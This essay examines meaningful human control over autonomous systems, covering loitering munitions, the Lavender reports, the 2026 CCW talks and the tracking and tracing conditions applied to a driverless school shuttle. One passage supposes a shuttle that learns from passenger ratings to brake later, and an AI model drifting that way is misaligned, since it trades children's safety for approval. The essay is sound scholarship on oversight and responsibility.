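Systems that learn are a problem for the claim that a machine consists of human choices. A fraud-detection system may learn to give higher scores to people who have recently moved house, although no developer decided that it should. The developers chose the data and the training method, and the pattern emerged from them. It is more accurate to say that people chose the conditions under which the system's behaviour developed.

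Makers can still be responsible for what a machine does without being able to predict each action. A dog's owner who knows that it bites can keep it on a lead without knowing which visitor it would bite. Makers can likewise anticipate kinds of failure and limit what the machine can do, as EU machinery law requires for robots that learn. Kropp and Renner point out that Noah's wristband might tell him to do calming exercises while he is playing sport. Its makers can foresee this without predicting any particular match, because exercise raises the heart rate.

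Other effects are harder to anticipate. Noah's family might learn from the signals which situations cause him stress and begin to avoid them, which his therapists believe would make his anxiety worse. If the makers had not thought of this, it could be unfair to blame them for the first case, but once a therapist had reported it, they would have to warn other families or change the device. Building the device does not by itself make anyone blameworthy for harm that no reasonable maker could have foreseen or discovered in time, although the law may still require the manufacturer to pay for it.

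### The landmine problem

If everyone who helped to make a machine counts as being in the loop, every machine so far has had a human in the loop. Anderson and Fort cite a 2020 article by Hammes, who criticised defining "out of the loop" weapons as those that operate without human input. He argued that people will always have to design, build, position and program such weapons, at least until AI can take over those tasks too.

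A landmine and a remotely piloted aircraft both contain a great deal of human work. Engineers designed the landmine, a factory built it and a soldier buried it, but none of them can stop it from exploding years later when someone steps on it. The aircraft's crew can look at the target on a screen and decide not to fire. A term that covered all human work would not show whether anyone can still stop the weapon, which is the difference that matters most to the person in danger.

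The best answer is that Anderson and Fort want to replace the phrase, not extend it to every maker. But their scale handles this example no better. The soldier who lays mines and the pilot who flies the aircraft might both rate 112, because their armed forces can replace either of them, neither has a say in the design, and both stay until the operation is over. The rating leaves out the pilot's ability to hold fire, which the soldier no longer has.

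It is better to ask separately who shaped the machine and who can still stop it. Many people shaped the landmine, but nobody can stop it. The question about the loop still matters because, if nobody can decide at the moment of harm, the people who designed the mine, ordered it and chose where to bury it have made the whole decision in advance, with no operator to share it.

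## Meaningful human control of weapons

A weapon that flies over a region searching for its own target raises the same problem as a landmine, but over a much larger area. The phrase "meaningful human control" comes from the campaign to restrict such weapons. Governments have argued for more than a decade about what the law should require.

### From a slogan to a list of conditions

The British campaign group Article 36 proposed the phrase "meaningful human control" in 2013, when it called for such control over individual attacks. *A Practicable Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control* cites two papers the group wrote that year, one on British policy and one for delegates to arms talks in Geneva. The word "meaningful" matters because a soldier who presses a button whenever a light comes on controls the weapon only in name.

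Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre, two American security analysts, tried to work out what "meaningful" could require in a paper for the think tank CNAS (2015). They arrived at three conditions:

- The people who use the weapon make informed, conscious decisions about using it.
- They have enough information about the target, the weapon and the surroundings to judge whether the attack is lawful.
- Engineers have designed and tested the weapon so that people can control it, and its users have proper training.

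The third condition concerns people who may never see a battlefield. The Modern War Institute's *What is meaningful human control anyway* goes further, arguing that militaries overlook opportunities to build in control earlier in a weapon's life.

### One munition under several formulas

A loitering munition is a small aircraft that carries a warhead, circles until it finds a target and then dives into it. Suppose a commander launches one to search a square of desert four kilometres across for up to 30 minutes and attack armoured vehicles there. Nobody approves anything after the launch. The munition compares its camera images with stored patterns, and after 20 minutes it dives at a vehicle that matches.

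Some one-way attack drones have less freedom. The US military used one called LUCAS in its war on Iran in February 2026, and RSIS's *International regulation of lethal autonomous weapon systems* (2026) describes it as navigating autonomously towards a target. A drone can navigate autonomously even if a person has chosen the target.

Whether the commander controls the attack depends partly on what counts as an attack. If the whole mission is one attack, she decided on it herself, but if each dive is a separate attack, she decided only the conditions under which one would happen. Horowitz and Scharre's second condition is more useful because it depends on what she knows. To meet it, she would need good reason to believe that nothing else resembling an armoured vehicle will enter the square during the next half hour.

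That belief becomes less reliable the longer the munition stays in the air. If a civilian bulldozer crosses the square once every ten hours on average, at random times, the chance that at least one crosses within 30 minutes is about 5 percent. Over 24 hours, with the same weapon and the same order from the commander, it is about 91 percent.

The US Department of Defense instead requires, in Directive 3000.09, that designers build autonomous weapons so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The commander can exercise that judgment when launching the munition and need not approve its final dive. The standard sets no minimum, and people can reasonably disagree about which level is appropriate. According to the Lieber Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained*, the military's other law-of-war rules are also meant to ensure that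 autonomous weapons distinguish soldiers from civilians, avoid disproportionate harm and allow for precautions.

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the law of war, focuses on a weapon's effects. It told diplomats in Geneva that people must be able to anticipate, direct and limit what a weapon does in a specific attack, but that the law does not necessarily require direct control over the weapon itself, according to the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), an automatic transcript of the session. In a working paper for the same talks, the ICRC (2026) proposed banning autonomous weapons that target people directly and restricting the others to "military objectives by nature". These include tanks, but not a civilian lorry carrying ammunition, which becomes a military objective only through its use, something a camera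 may not reveal.

The table applies these approaches to four versions of the mission.

| Mission | Horowitz and Scharre's conditions | The US formula | The ICRC's proposals |
|---|---|---|---|
| An operator sees each vehicle on video and approves the dive | Met, if she has the time and evidence to judge | Allowed | Allowed, since a person selects the target |
| 30 minutes over empty desert, armoured vehicles only | Probably met | Allowed | Probably allowed |
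| 24 hours over a town, armoured vehicles only | Probably not met, because her information goes out of date | Not excluded by the formula, though the law of war may forbid it | Probably forbidden, because she cannot anticipate the effects |
| 30 minutes over empty desert, people carrying rifles | Open to argument | Not excluded by the formula | Forbidden |

The US formula and the ICRC's proposals differ most on the last mission. Even an ICRC supporter could accept the second mission, although nobody confirms the target.

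### Twenty seconds for each name

Requiring a person to approve every target does not guarantee control either. In April 2024 the journalist Yuval Abraham, citing six Israeli intelligence officers, reported in +972 Magazine and Local Call that the Israeli army had used a system called Lavender to mark Palestinians in Gaza as suspected militants. According to his report, officers often spent about 20 seconds on each name before authorising a strike, mainly to check that the target was male, although the army knew that the system was wrong in about one case in ten.

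The army denied using an AI system that identifies terrorists or predicts whether someone is one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence and said its rules required analysts to examine each target independently.

The two accounts disagree about what the system did and how carefully people checked it. Neither is conclusive, because analysts under pressure may not have followed the rule requiring independent checks, and the six anonymous officers' experience may not be representative of the whole army. Records of how long each approval took, which evidence the analysts opened and how many names they rejected could resolve much of the disagreement, but outsiders do not have them.

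If Abraham's account is accurate, every strike had a human in the loop in the strict sense. But at 20 seconds per name, an officer could approve 180 an hour, and checking that a target is male does not show whether he is a fighter. The officer would have made a conscious decision without the information that Horowitz and Scharre's second condition requires. The commander who launches a munition over an empty desert may have much better grounds for her decision, even though she never sees the target.

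Lavender would probably also fall outside the talks in Geneva, which concern weapons that select and attack targets on their own. Lavender proposes names and leaves the strikes to people, even if they approve its suggestions quickly.

### What the experts agreed in September 2026

The Geneva talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty whose protocols cover mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers, among others. Its members decide by consensus, so a single government can block a proposal that most others support.

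On 4 September 2026, a group of governmental experts agreed on a report with elements for a possible instrument on lethal autonomous weapons. The group's chair, Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, presented the report the following week at a preparatory meeting (automatically transcribed in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties to the Convention*). He said the elements require control and human judgment to ensure compliance with the international law that applies in armed conflict, and specify how people exercise that control and judgment. Italy added that people can exercise them directly or indirectly.

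The order of the words was contentious. In December 2025 the group's draft, the CCW GGE on LAWS's *Rolling Text* (2025), still called for "context-appropriate human judgement and control". By the following September the phrase had become "control and human judgment". "Human" no longer describes "control" in the newer version, so the control could be technical, such as software that keeps a munition inside its assigned area.

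Israel supported the change because some readers might take the older phrase to mean continuous human control of a weapon in operation. It argued that people can exercise judgment through a weapon's design, its operating limits and the decision to activate it. The United Kingdom also preferred the new order and said human mechanisms are only one part of the controls that may be needed. Greece and Canada preferred the old wording but could accept the new one. Bangladesh warned that "directly or indirectly" should not allow human involvement to become "merely remote or procedural".

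Delegates proposed a stricter text under which people would keep the capacity to give effect to their judgment throughout a weapon's operation. Singapore resisted this, replying that air defence systems may have only seconds to stop an incoming missile, too little time for a person to intervene meaningfully. This is a strong argument about air defence, where the targets are missiles and a late response can be fatal, but it applies less well to a loitering munition, which can often circle again while a person checks the target.

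The campaigners were less absolute on this point than their slogan might suggest. In 2025, Human Rights Watch (2025) agreed that "absolute human control is not required", but it wanted to know what "direct" and "indirect" control meant. A year later it urged governments to keep four practical measures that were then in the draft, according to Human Rights Watch's *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2026):

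- oversight by a responsible chain of command
- limits on matters such as the type of target, the area, the duration and the number of engagements
- assurances that only a person can change the targets and the limits of the mission
- the ability to deactivate or neutralise the weapon

The ICRC regarded these as a minimum and pointed out that they set no thresholds, such as a maximum area. Canada did not consider them cumulative obligations. In the case of the munition over the desert, the ICRC's view would require the commander to have all four safeguards, though she could adapt the details to the mission. Canada's view might allow her to do without a way to call the munition back if the other limits seemed sufficient.

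Some of this detail was later removed. Austria complained at the preparatory meeting that a few delegations had introduced fundamental changes at the last minute and that the group had deleted important paragraphs. Panama regretted the loss of practical guidance on how to apply human judgment and control. France listed several missing points, including legal reviews of modified systems and limits on a weapon's ability to change the parameters of its own mission. Without such limits, even if a commander carefully chose an area of desert, the munition could extend its search to the next village.

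The chair also clarified that whether the elements cover a weapon depends on what it can do, not on what its designers intended it for. According to a United Nations transcript, hours before the group adopted the report he distinguished between a group of targets that people have selected and a category within which the weapon selects its own. On his reading, the definition covers a munition sent to attack any armoured vehicle in an area, but appears to exclude one that can attack only a particular formation that officers have identified.

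### Two more years without a decision on binding rules

Governments disagree about whether these elements should become law. Russia considers existing law fully applicable and sees no convincing argument for further restrictions. It accepts that human control helps ensure compliance, but wants each state to choose what form it takes. The United States welcomed the paragraphs on control and human judgment, and asked for more time to work out how existing rules apply. Both oppose a new binding instrument because they consider existing law sufficient, Reuters reported in an article carried by ThePrint.

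Austria, Switzerland, Panama and South Africa were among the states that wanted to negotiate. Austria argued that different national interpretations could undermine the law and that another round of discussion would settle nothing. By August, over 70 states had said they were ready to negotiate from the experts' text, according to Stop Killer Robots (2026), a coalition of campaign groups. In October, 163 states in the UN General Assembly's First Committee, which deals with disarmament, backed a resolution calling for negotiations.

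The treaty's members met for their five-yearly Review Conference in Geneva on 16 November. It ended early on 21 November with a mandate for the experts to develop an instrument in 2027 and 2028, Anews reported. The experts are to recommend its legal form in 2028. According to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*, the conference president told reporters that the members settled on the word "develop" because some delegations had objected to "negotiate".

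The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called the mandate a "significant achievement" and said that binding rules were still possible. The ICRC understandably regretted a missed opportunity, since the group had already spent three years formulating elements of an instrument without deciding its nature. The new mandate at least obliges the experts to make a recommendation on that question. But the consensus rule still applies, so a Russian or American objection in Geneva can block agreement despite the 163 votes in New York. States that want a treaty could negotiate one through the General Assembly instead, though the main military powers might then refuse to join it.

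### Three problems for the concept

The philosopher Linda Eggert has raised three problems for meaningful human control. They concern compliance with the law, human dignity and responsibility, which are also the main reasons people give for demanding such control.

Human control may be neither sufficient nor necessary for an attack to comply with the law of war. A pilot in full control of an aircraft can deliberately bomb a hospital, while a well-tested autonomous munition over an empty desert may hit only tanks. The Modern War Institute points out that the law of war does not explicitly require human control. It requires any weapon to comply with existing obligations, however people achieve this.

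*Toward a Normative Model of Meaningful Human Control over Weapons Systems* proposes that stricter levels of human control should apply by default, because nobody knows well enough how autonomous weapons will behave. This puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to remove the person. Because the argument rests on uncertainty, good test results could weaken it for a particular weapon and setting. Such results would be easier to obtain for a weapon used against radar stations in a desert than for one used against fighters in a city, which would also have to recognise someone who is surrendering.

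The objection based on **dignity** is that a machine cannot understand what it means to end a life, so it should not choose whom to kill. But an artillery crew firing at map coordinates does not consider its victims individually either, and a person who spends 20 seconds checking that a target is male shows him little respect. *Lethal autonomous weapon systems and respect for human dignity* argues that a weapon meets the basic standard of respect if and only if it acts as a responsible combatant would, which includes minimising incidental harm to non-combatants. The article leaves open whether any autonomous weapon can do this.

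Defenders of human control can answer that it matters who makes the decision, as well as how the weapon behaves. The *Normative Model* reserves decisions about people's lives, bodies and property for moral agents. Shany (2025), in *Programmed to Obey*, similarly links dignity with agency and the importance of choice. A soldier who may lawfully shoot an enemy can still decide not to, perhaps because the enemy is bathing or carrying a wounded friend, whereas a munition has only the exceptions its designers gave it. This argument is a good reason to ban weapons that target people, as the ICRC proposes, but it is weaker when the target is an unmanned radar station.

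The person in control of an autonomous weapon may not be the right one to blame when it violates the law. Panama told the experts that human control is necessary to determine who is legally responsible for such a violation. But an officer who has to approve 180 names an hour could end up in a "moral crumple zone", blamed for failures they had little power to prevent.

Nathan Wood, of Hamburg University of Technology, replies that people can retain control and responsibility even when they cannot intervene after launch. In his view, limits set beforehand on the operation and the permitted targets are enough to keep both clear. The commander who sends the munition over the desert chooses the place, the time and the kind of target, so she can be held responsible for those choices, and for recklessness if she sends the same munition over a town for a day.

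Wood's argument is persuasive as long as the weapon stays within its limits. If the munition leaves the square because of a software fault, the commander may have done nothing wrong, and investigators would have to look at how the manufacturer tested the munition and why the army accepted it. If competent testing could easily have missed the fault, perhaps no one deserves blame, though the state that used the weapon may still owe the victims compensation.

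## Control as responsiveness to human reasons

The arguments about weapons did not settle what makes human control meaningful. In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) proposed a general answer that would also fit civilian machines such as self-driving cars. On their account, a system's behaviour must respond to the right human reasons, and at least one person must understand both the system and their own responsibility for it, but nobody has to be at the controls.

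### Guidance control

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven adapted a theory of moral responsibility that the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza published in 1998. It belongs to the compatibilist tradition, which holds that people can be responsible for their actions even if everything they do has causes. In this theory, responsibility depends on the kind of process that led to the action. This makes the theory easier to extend to machines, because handing a decision to a device does not automatically end human responsibility for it.

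Fischer and Ravizza say that people are responsible for an action if they have "guidance control" over it. This requires that the process by which they decide is their own and is moderately responsive to reasons, meaning that it enables them, in a wide enough range of situations, to recognise a strong reason to act differently and to act on it.

Someone with severe agoraphobia may see an injured person in the street, know that she ought to help and still be unable to leave the house. Her decision process does not respond well enough to a reason she accepts. A victim of brainwashing may respond to reasons very well, but somebody else put his decision process in place. To own a process, people must see that their decisions affect the world and that others may praise or blame them for it, and they must have good evidence for both beliefs. Anyone who knowingly settles an important matter by tossing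 a coin owns that method and remains responsible for the result.

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven treat a machine as part of the process through which people act. A brain belongs to one person, but one company may write a vehicle's software, another may run the vehicle, and a town may decide where it goes. The two philosophers therefore had to change the ownership condition more than the responsiveness condition.

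### Tracking

The tracking condition replaces responsiveness to reasons. It requires a system to respond "demonstrably and verifiably" to the human moral reasons relevant in the circumstances, no matter how many devices and layers of software separate people from the effects. The system must also respond to the relevant facts around it. For example, a vehicle must be able to detect children to carry out anyone's wish to protect them.

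The word "tracking" comes from the philosopher Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge, in which a belief is knowledge only if it would have changed had the facts been different. Suppose a tennis fan sees Roger Federer reach match point in a final, switches off the television and concludes that he has won. But rain had interrupted the match, and the broadcaster was showing last year's final. Federer does go on to win, so the fan's belief is true, but it is not knowledge, because the fan would have believed the same thing if Federer had lost.

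A machine can also be right by accident. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe software that seemed to distinguish wolves from huskies in photographs but was actually detecting snow, which was in the background of most of the wolf pictures. It would have labelled a husky in the snow a wolf. Good results therefore do not prove that a system tracks the relevant reasons. One has to find out what it would do if only the relevant fact changed, and what it would do if that fact stayed the same and everything else changed.

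Tracking does not have to be perfect, and how reliable it must be depends on the system's purpose. A care robot, for example, should respond more readily to signs of distress than a robot that serves customers in a shop.

The condition requires only that the reasons be human, so they can be those of a designer or a legislator as well as an operator, and they can be bad. If a commander knows that a weapon cannot comply with the law of war and uses it for an unlawful attack, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven consider the weapon to be under her control, because it does what she wants. Their account is meant to ensure that somebody is responsible for a system, but it does not guarantee that people will use the system well.

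### Tracing

A drunk driver may be incapable of driving safely at the moment of a crash, but he is still responsible because he chose to drink when he knew he would drive. Philosophers say that his responsibility traces back to that choice. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven extend this idea from one person's earlier choices to the many people who make and use a machine. Among those who design, program, operate or deploy it, there must be at least one person who

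- understands, or is in a position to understand, what the system can do and what effects its use may have, and
- understands, or is in a position to understand, that others may legitimately hold them morally responsible because of those effects and their own role.

The same person has to meet both parts of the condition. If a weapon's programmers know its limits but think that only commanders are responsible for its use, while the commanders accept responsibility but overestimate the weapon, each group meets only one part. The result is a responsibility gap.

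An operator who presses a button whenever a light comes on may meet neither the tracking condition nor the tracing condition. If a faulty sensor controls the light, her action doesn't respond to anyone's reasons, so tracking fails. If nobody has told her what the button does or that she will have to answer for pressing it, tracing fails too. A machine with nobody at the controls can meet both conditions if it responds to the relevant human reasons and a manager understands it and accepts responsibility for it. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven present the two conditions as necessary for meaningful control, so meeting them may not be enough.

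Their account gives designers a large role. Before take-off, a pilot has a duty to check whether the aircraft's systems will let her do what she ought to do, such as override the automatic collision avoidance when the other plane's pilot has done so. She cannot inspect everything herself, so she relies on engineers and mechanics. Designers therefore have a duty not to make her checks impossible or unduly difficult. If she could not have known about a defect, responsibility may trace back to the designers.

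This account largely answers Anderson and Fort's complaint that talk of the loop leaves out the people who make machines, because a designer can be the person whose reasons a system tracks, the person who meets the tracing condition, or both. It also distinguishes people who contributed to a machine from those who understand what it may do and accept responsibility for it, which Anderson and Fort's scale of participation does not.

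### A shuttle in a school street

Suppose a driverless shuttle with no steering wheel takes pupils from a railway station to a primary school. A remote supervisor watches twelve such shuttles on screens and can stop any of them.

Lawmakers, the town, the transport company and the passengers all have reasons that affect how the shuttle should drive. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven would require an automated vehicle to be able to obey all traffic rules at all times and to follow some of the unwritten conventions that protect road users. It need not adopt an individual driver's peculiar reading of the rules. On this view, the shuttle should keep to its timetable only as far as the law and the children's safety allow.

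| What changes in the street | Whose reasons are relevant | What the shuttle should do |
|---|---|---|
| A child steps out from behind a parked van | Lawmakers and the town, who want to protect pedestrians | Brake immediately |
| Someone puts up a poster showing a child | Nobody's | Drive on |
| A crossing guard signals to stop although the road looks clear | Lawmakers, who gave the guard this authority | Stop and wait |
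| The shuttle falls four minutes behind schedule | The company and the passengers | Make up time only within the speed limit |
| A parent waves it on while children are still crossing | The parent, but the town's reasons matter more | Stay where it is |

The wolf software would have failed a test like the poster. A shuttle that brakes for anything shaped like a child may have a perfect safety record and still be responding to the shape rather than to the child.

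The shuttle must also be able to stop in time once it recognises the child. Suppose the child steps out six metres ahead, the software takes 0.3 seconds to react, and the brakes reduce the speed by 4 metres per second every second. At 25 km/h the shuttle needs about 8.1 metres to stop and hits her. At 15 km/h it needs about 3.4 metres. Whoever sets the speed therefore decides whether the shuttle can act on the town's reasons. The supervisor could not make up for a speed that is too high. If she takes 1.5 seconds to press the stop button, the shuttle travels more than six metres before it begins to brake, even at 15 km/h.

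The town could also ban parking near the gate, so that no van hides the child. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven regard changing the surroundings as a legitimate way to satisfy the tracking condition. They suggest separate lanes for automated vehicles that cannot deal safely with cyclists and pedestrians.

Whether the shuttle meets the tracing condition depends on what the people around it know:

| Person | Understands what the shuttle can and cannot do? | Understands their own responsibility? |
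|---|---|---|
| Software designer | Yes, she knows that it often misses small children when the sun is low | No, she thinks the transport company alone is responsible for where it runs |
| Operations manager | No, he has only read the sales brochure | Yes, he approved the route and expects parents to hold him responsible |
| Remote supervisor | No, her training covered only the alarms and the stop button | No, her employer has told her that she is just a backup |

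Nobody in this table meets the tracing condition, although one of the three has a stop button. The company could solve the problem by having the designer explain the test results to the manager and by letting the manager suspend the service on mornings with low sun. The manager would then meet both parts of the condition without touching the shuttle's controls.

The words "in a position to understand" make the condition harder to apply. If the designer had sent the manager a clear two-page warning and he had ignored it, he would have been in a position to understand, and it would be fair to blame him. Blaming him would be much less fair if she had buried the warning in a 900-page technical file. The condition would lose most of its value if a company could meet it just by making documents available.

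### When reasons conflict

Giulio Mecacci and Santoni de Sio later ordered reasons by how close they are to the action. A driver may steer right because she intends to leave the motorway, which is a proximal reason. Her increasingly distal reasons are to get home and to be rested for work. Calvert (2025), in *Principles and Framework for the Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control*, explains that distal reasons account for why a system adopts a strategy and proximal ones for how it applies that strategy. Society's values and norms are at the distal end.

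This ordering helps designers find reasons they might otherwise miss. A team that thinks only about the supervisor's commands could overlook the town's aim of letting children walk to school safely. But a reason's closeness to the action doesn't show how important it is. The crossing guard's signal and the parent's wave are both very close to the shuttle's next movement, but the shuttle should obey only the guard's signal.

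The scale therefore cannot settle a conflict between people's reasons. The headteacher might want the shuttle to stop at the gate so that small children walk less, while residents want it to stop 200 metres away to keep the street clear. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept that deciding whose reasons are relevant is a moral judgment. Two people who agree on the definition can still disagree about whether a particular shuttle meets it.

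No definition of control could determine where the shuttle should stop, and a bus company with human drivers would face the same dispute. A critic could say that the account therefore leaves out the hardest part, but it is reasonable to ask only that somebody with the right authority settle the matter before the service starts and that the shuttle then follow the decision.

The residents who lose the argument might still object that the shuttle is not under *their* control, and they would be right. *Introduction to meaningful human control of artificially intelligent systems* (Abbink, Amoroso and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes individual control within a technical system from the control that society keeps over technology. A shuttle can be under the town's control without being under that of its passengers or neighbours, so the claim that a system is under meaningful human control is incomplete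 unless it specifies whose control.

### Good behaviour or control?

If a shuttle stops for every child, one could call that good behaviour and doubt that it has anything to do with control. The strength of this objection depends on how one interprets the ambiguous term "reasons" in the tracking condition.

Philosophers distinguish between motivating and normative reasons. A motivating reason is what moves someone to act, usually a belief combined with a desire. A normative reason is a fact that counts in favour of an action, whether or not anyone is aware of it. If the supervisor wrongly believes that the road is icy, she has a motivating reason to slow the shuttle down, but there is no ice to justify it. Ice that nobody has noticed is a normative reason to slow down, although it motivates nobody to do so.

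Work that develops the account often describes reasons as intentions and plans, which suggests motivating reasons, but guidance control depends on normative reasons. A person with an irresistible addiction acts on a motivating reason, because she wants the drug and believes it will satisfy her. She lacks control because she cannot respond to the facts that count against taking it. For Fischer and Ravizza's theory to support the tracking condition, the shuttle must respond to ice on the road rather than to the supervisor's beliefs about it.

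This repair creates a new problem. When a child is about to step into the road, the designer, the manager and the supervisor all share the same reason for the shuttle to brake. According to some moral theories, including classical utilitarianism, all moral reasons are shared in this way. The shuttle's response to the child therefore cannot show which of the three is responsible for that response.

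Defenders of the account could reject those theories, but many philosophers hold them. Defenders could instead return to motivating reasons, but they would then need to support the tracking condition with something other than guidance control. It seems best to use the tracking condition only to specify what a system must respond to, and the tracing condition to determine who is responsible.

That concedes part of the objection, because tracking alone then describes a well-behaved machine. If the shuttle stopped for children but nobody understood why or when it might fail, it would be safe without being under anyone's control. The tracing condition adds a person who knows how the shuttle is likely to behave, but that person may have no power over it. A designer who has left the company may understand the shuttle perfectly and feel responsible for it, yet be unable to take it off the road.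 Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven evidently want tracing to include this power, since they write that it requires people who can take active steps to prevent harm. Their formal definition should have included that requirement.

The repair also affects the case of the commander who knowingly launches an unlawful attack. Her weapon responds to her wishes but not to the presence of civilians, which is a strong normative reason against the attack. On the repaired reading, the weapon therefore fails the tracking condition, although she is plainly responsible. One could reply that the commander is part of the system and could have responded to the civilians' presence. This gives the right verdict in her case but makes the condition much easier to meet, because almost any machine would pass as long as a competent person decided when to use it.

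### Four properties for designers

An engineer cannot build a shuttle from the two conditions alone. In *Meaningful human control*, Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues (2022) turned the conditions into four properties that a design team can work on. They applied these properties to automated cars and to hiring software that scores applicants on their facial expressions, word choice and tone of voice in recorded video interviews. The shuttle examples below are illustrations.

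| Property | In the shuttle | In the hiring software |
|---|---|---|
| The system stays within an explicit domain that covers what it ought to do as well as what it can do | The company specifies the streets, weather and hours, and decides whether it should run at all while children are arriving | The employer decides how to weigh a larger pool of applicants against their control over how they present themselves |
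| People and the AI have compatible representations of each other and the situation | The supervisor knows when the sensors are unreliable, and the software represents whatever it needs to know about pedestrians | Employer, applicants and software mean the same thing by "creativity" or "teamwork" |
| People have the ability and authority to act on their responsibility | The manager can suspend the route and knows when he should | The recruiter assesses applicants herself and does not merely sign off the scores |
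| Explicit links connect the AI's actions to human decisions | The records show who chose the speed and why | An explanation connects a score to what the job requires |

The second property raises the practical question of how much information a machine should have. An automated car might need only a pedestrian's position and path, or it might also need to estimate their height, age and intentions. On a school street, height could be useful because small children are more likely to run into the road. But each additional estimate can be wrong, and a system that relies on height to recognise children might mistake a short adult for a child.

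For the third property, Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues adopt the rule that nobody should have more responsibility than authority, or more authority than ability. The shuttle's remote supervisor has the authority to stop all twelve vehicles, but she can watch only one or two closely at a time. Her employer should therefore hold her responsible for much less than her authority to stop all twelve would imply. This rule fills the gap in the definition of tracing and helps to prevent moral crumple zones.

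Under the fourth property, anyone who makes a morally important decision about the system should know at the time that they are responsible for it, and investigators should be able to trace an accident back to the decisions that led to it. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues acknowledge that this may be more demanding than the original tracing condition. One well-informed manager would satisfy the original, whereas their version covers everyone whose decisions have moral implications, including the person who chose the training data.

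They consider all four properties necessary, but not sufficient even together. Each is a matter of degree, and they do not specify how much of it a system needs. They also expect disagreement to keep the moral boundaries of a system's use unclear, so people have to decide when the system may cross them.

### Can one person understand a learning system?

Abbink and colleagues point out that many AI systems are hard even for their designers to understand fully. If the tracing condition required someone to explain every calculation in a large neural network, hardly any modern system would meet it.

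The condition requires less than that. The shuttle's manager has to know that the shuttle often fails to detect small children when the sun is low, but not how the network processes each image. Similarly, a bus driver needs to know the bus's stopping distance on a wet road, but not how the brakes are designed.

This reply works for failures already discovered. A learning system can also have weaknesses that no test has revealed, as the wolf software did before anyone showed it a husky in the snow. The manager can then understand only part of what the shuttle may do, but he can limit the service to the streets and weather that the tests covered, and suspend it when something unexpected happens. If the system is so unpredictable that nobody can describe its likely effects even within these limits, it fails the condition. That seems right, because the company would be exposing children to risks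 it could not describe.

But greater control in this sense can come with less safety. Abbink and colleagues warn against overrating human control, since a self-driving car, for example, never drives drunk. If a more opaque shuttle caused half as many injuries as one its manager understood well, then by this account the well-understood shuttle would be preferable on grounds of control, but many parents would choose the safer one. The account does not specify how much safety to give up for better understanding, so the town would have to decide.

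### Variable autonomy

Methnani, Aler Tubella and colleagues (2021) argue in *Let Me Take Over* that variable autonomy is a good way to achieve meaningful human control. In a system with variable autonomy, control can shift at any time between full operation by the machine, full remote control by a person, and some combination of the two.

Designers of such a system have to decide which functions can pass between the human and the software, who can start the transfer, and when. The supervisor might take over the shuttle's speed but not its steering. In some designs only she could start the transfer, while in others the software could also hand control to her, for instance when roadworks cover the lane markings. The transfer could happen before the shuttle enters the school street or only after an error.

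Variable autonomy can help with both conditions. A supervisor can respond to a reason that the software does not recognise, such as a police officer's improvised hand signals. Designers also have to decide in advance who takes over what, so people are more likely to know what they are responsible for. Methnani and colleagues cite earlier research in which robots performed better when people could take over at any point, but this does not show that responsibility became clearer.

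They also warn that a person may be unable to take over immediately, or may not respond at all. Suppose each of the twelve shuttles requests help twice an hour and each request takes the supervisor two minutes. She is busy for 48 minutes of every hour. If the requests arrive at random times and wait their turn, she will already be dealing with another when about four in five of them arrive. Each shuttle therefore needs a safe way to wait, and the company should not count on her for anything urgent.

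Methnani and colleagues apply the idea to the Apple Card, a credit card whose lending system came from Goldman Sachs. Customers complained that it gave men much higher credit limits than their wives, some of whom had better credit scores. When they appealed, staff told them that an algorithm had made the decision and that they could not challenge it. New York's financial regulator found no unlawful discrimination but criticised the lack of transparency and poor handling of appeals. Applicants had to wait six months before they could appeal, and the companies gave reasons for individual decisions only after the authorities intervened.

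Methnani and colleagues argue that variable autonomy would have let a designated person inspect a disputed decision, explain it and take over if the system was wrong. They consider continuous human oversight of such a system too labour-intensive to be feasible. Their remedy is sensible, but it would not require control to shift back and forth as it does with a robot. An ordinary appeals office would be enough, as long as its staff could see the reasons for a decision and had the power to change it. The case is better evidence for the tracing condition, because the people who understood the system were not the staff who answered customers.

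### Putting the account into practice

Calvert combines much of this work in a general framework for autonomous systems. Its nine principles include tracking and tracing, a clear division of roles between people and machine, the involvement of a wide range of stakeholders, and backups in case something fails. A diagram arranges everyone who can influence the machine by their distance from it. The user and any remote supervisor are closest, followed by designers, manufacturers and those who train users, and then by regulators, government and society.

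The framework's most useful addition is its account of how control changes once a system is in use. After a near miss on a sunny morning, the shuttle's supervisor may watch more closely when the sun is low. Calvert calls this learning from experience "implicit proximal updating". If parents complain and the manufacturer improves the software or the company retrains its supervisors, that is "explicit distal updating". Designers and regulators therefore keep some control over a machine that is already on the road.

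However, Calvert is too optimistic in assuming that using AI makes an automated vehicle better at following human reasons. Suppose the shuttle learns from passengers' ratings, and passengers dislike sudden braking. It may learn to brake later, which would please them but make it less responsive to the town's reasons. Somebody has to check after each change that the shuttle still tracks the reasons it tracked before.

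A regulator would also want to know whether the conditions can be measured. Calvert describes an earlier model, developed with colleagues, that scores how far each person involved in automated driving can exert meaningful control. A company could use such a score to compare a supervisor who watches twelve shuttles with one who watches three. But users would have to estimate people's knowledge and ability, and a single total could look adequate even if one person had all the knowledge and another accepted all the responsibility.

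Tracking is harder to measure. Calvert concedes that it is difficult to capture in a general framework, because people have to define and validate the relevant reasons for each system. The town could still test some of it by staging the situations in the school street with a dummy, changing one detail at a time. If the shuttle braked correctly in all 300 trials of a child stepping out, the town could be 95 percent confident that it fails in no more than about 1 percent of such cases. Even that might not be good enough, because with 50 such encounters a week, a 1 percent failure rate would mean a failure every two weeks on average. The trials would also cover only the reasons that somebody had thought to list.

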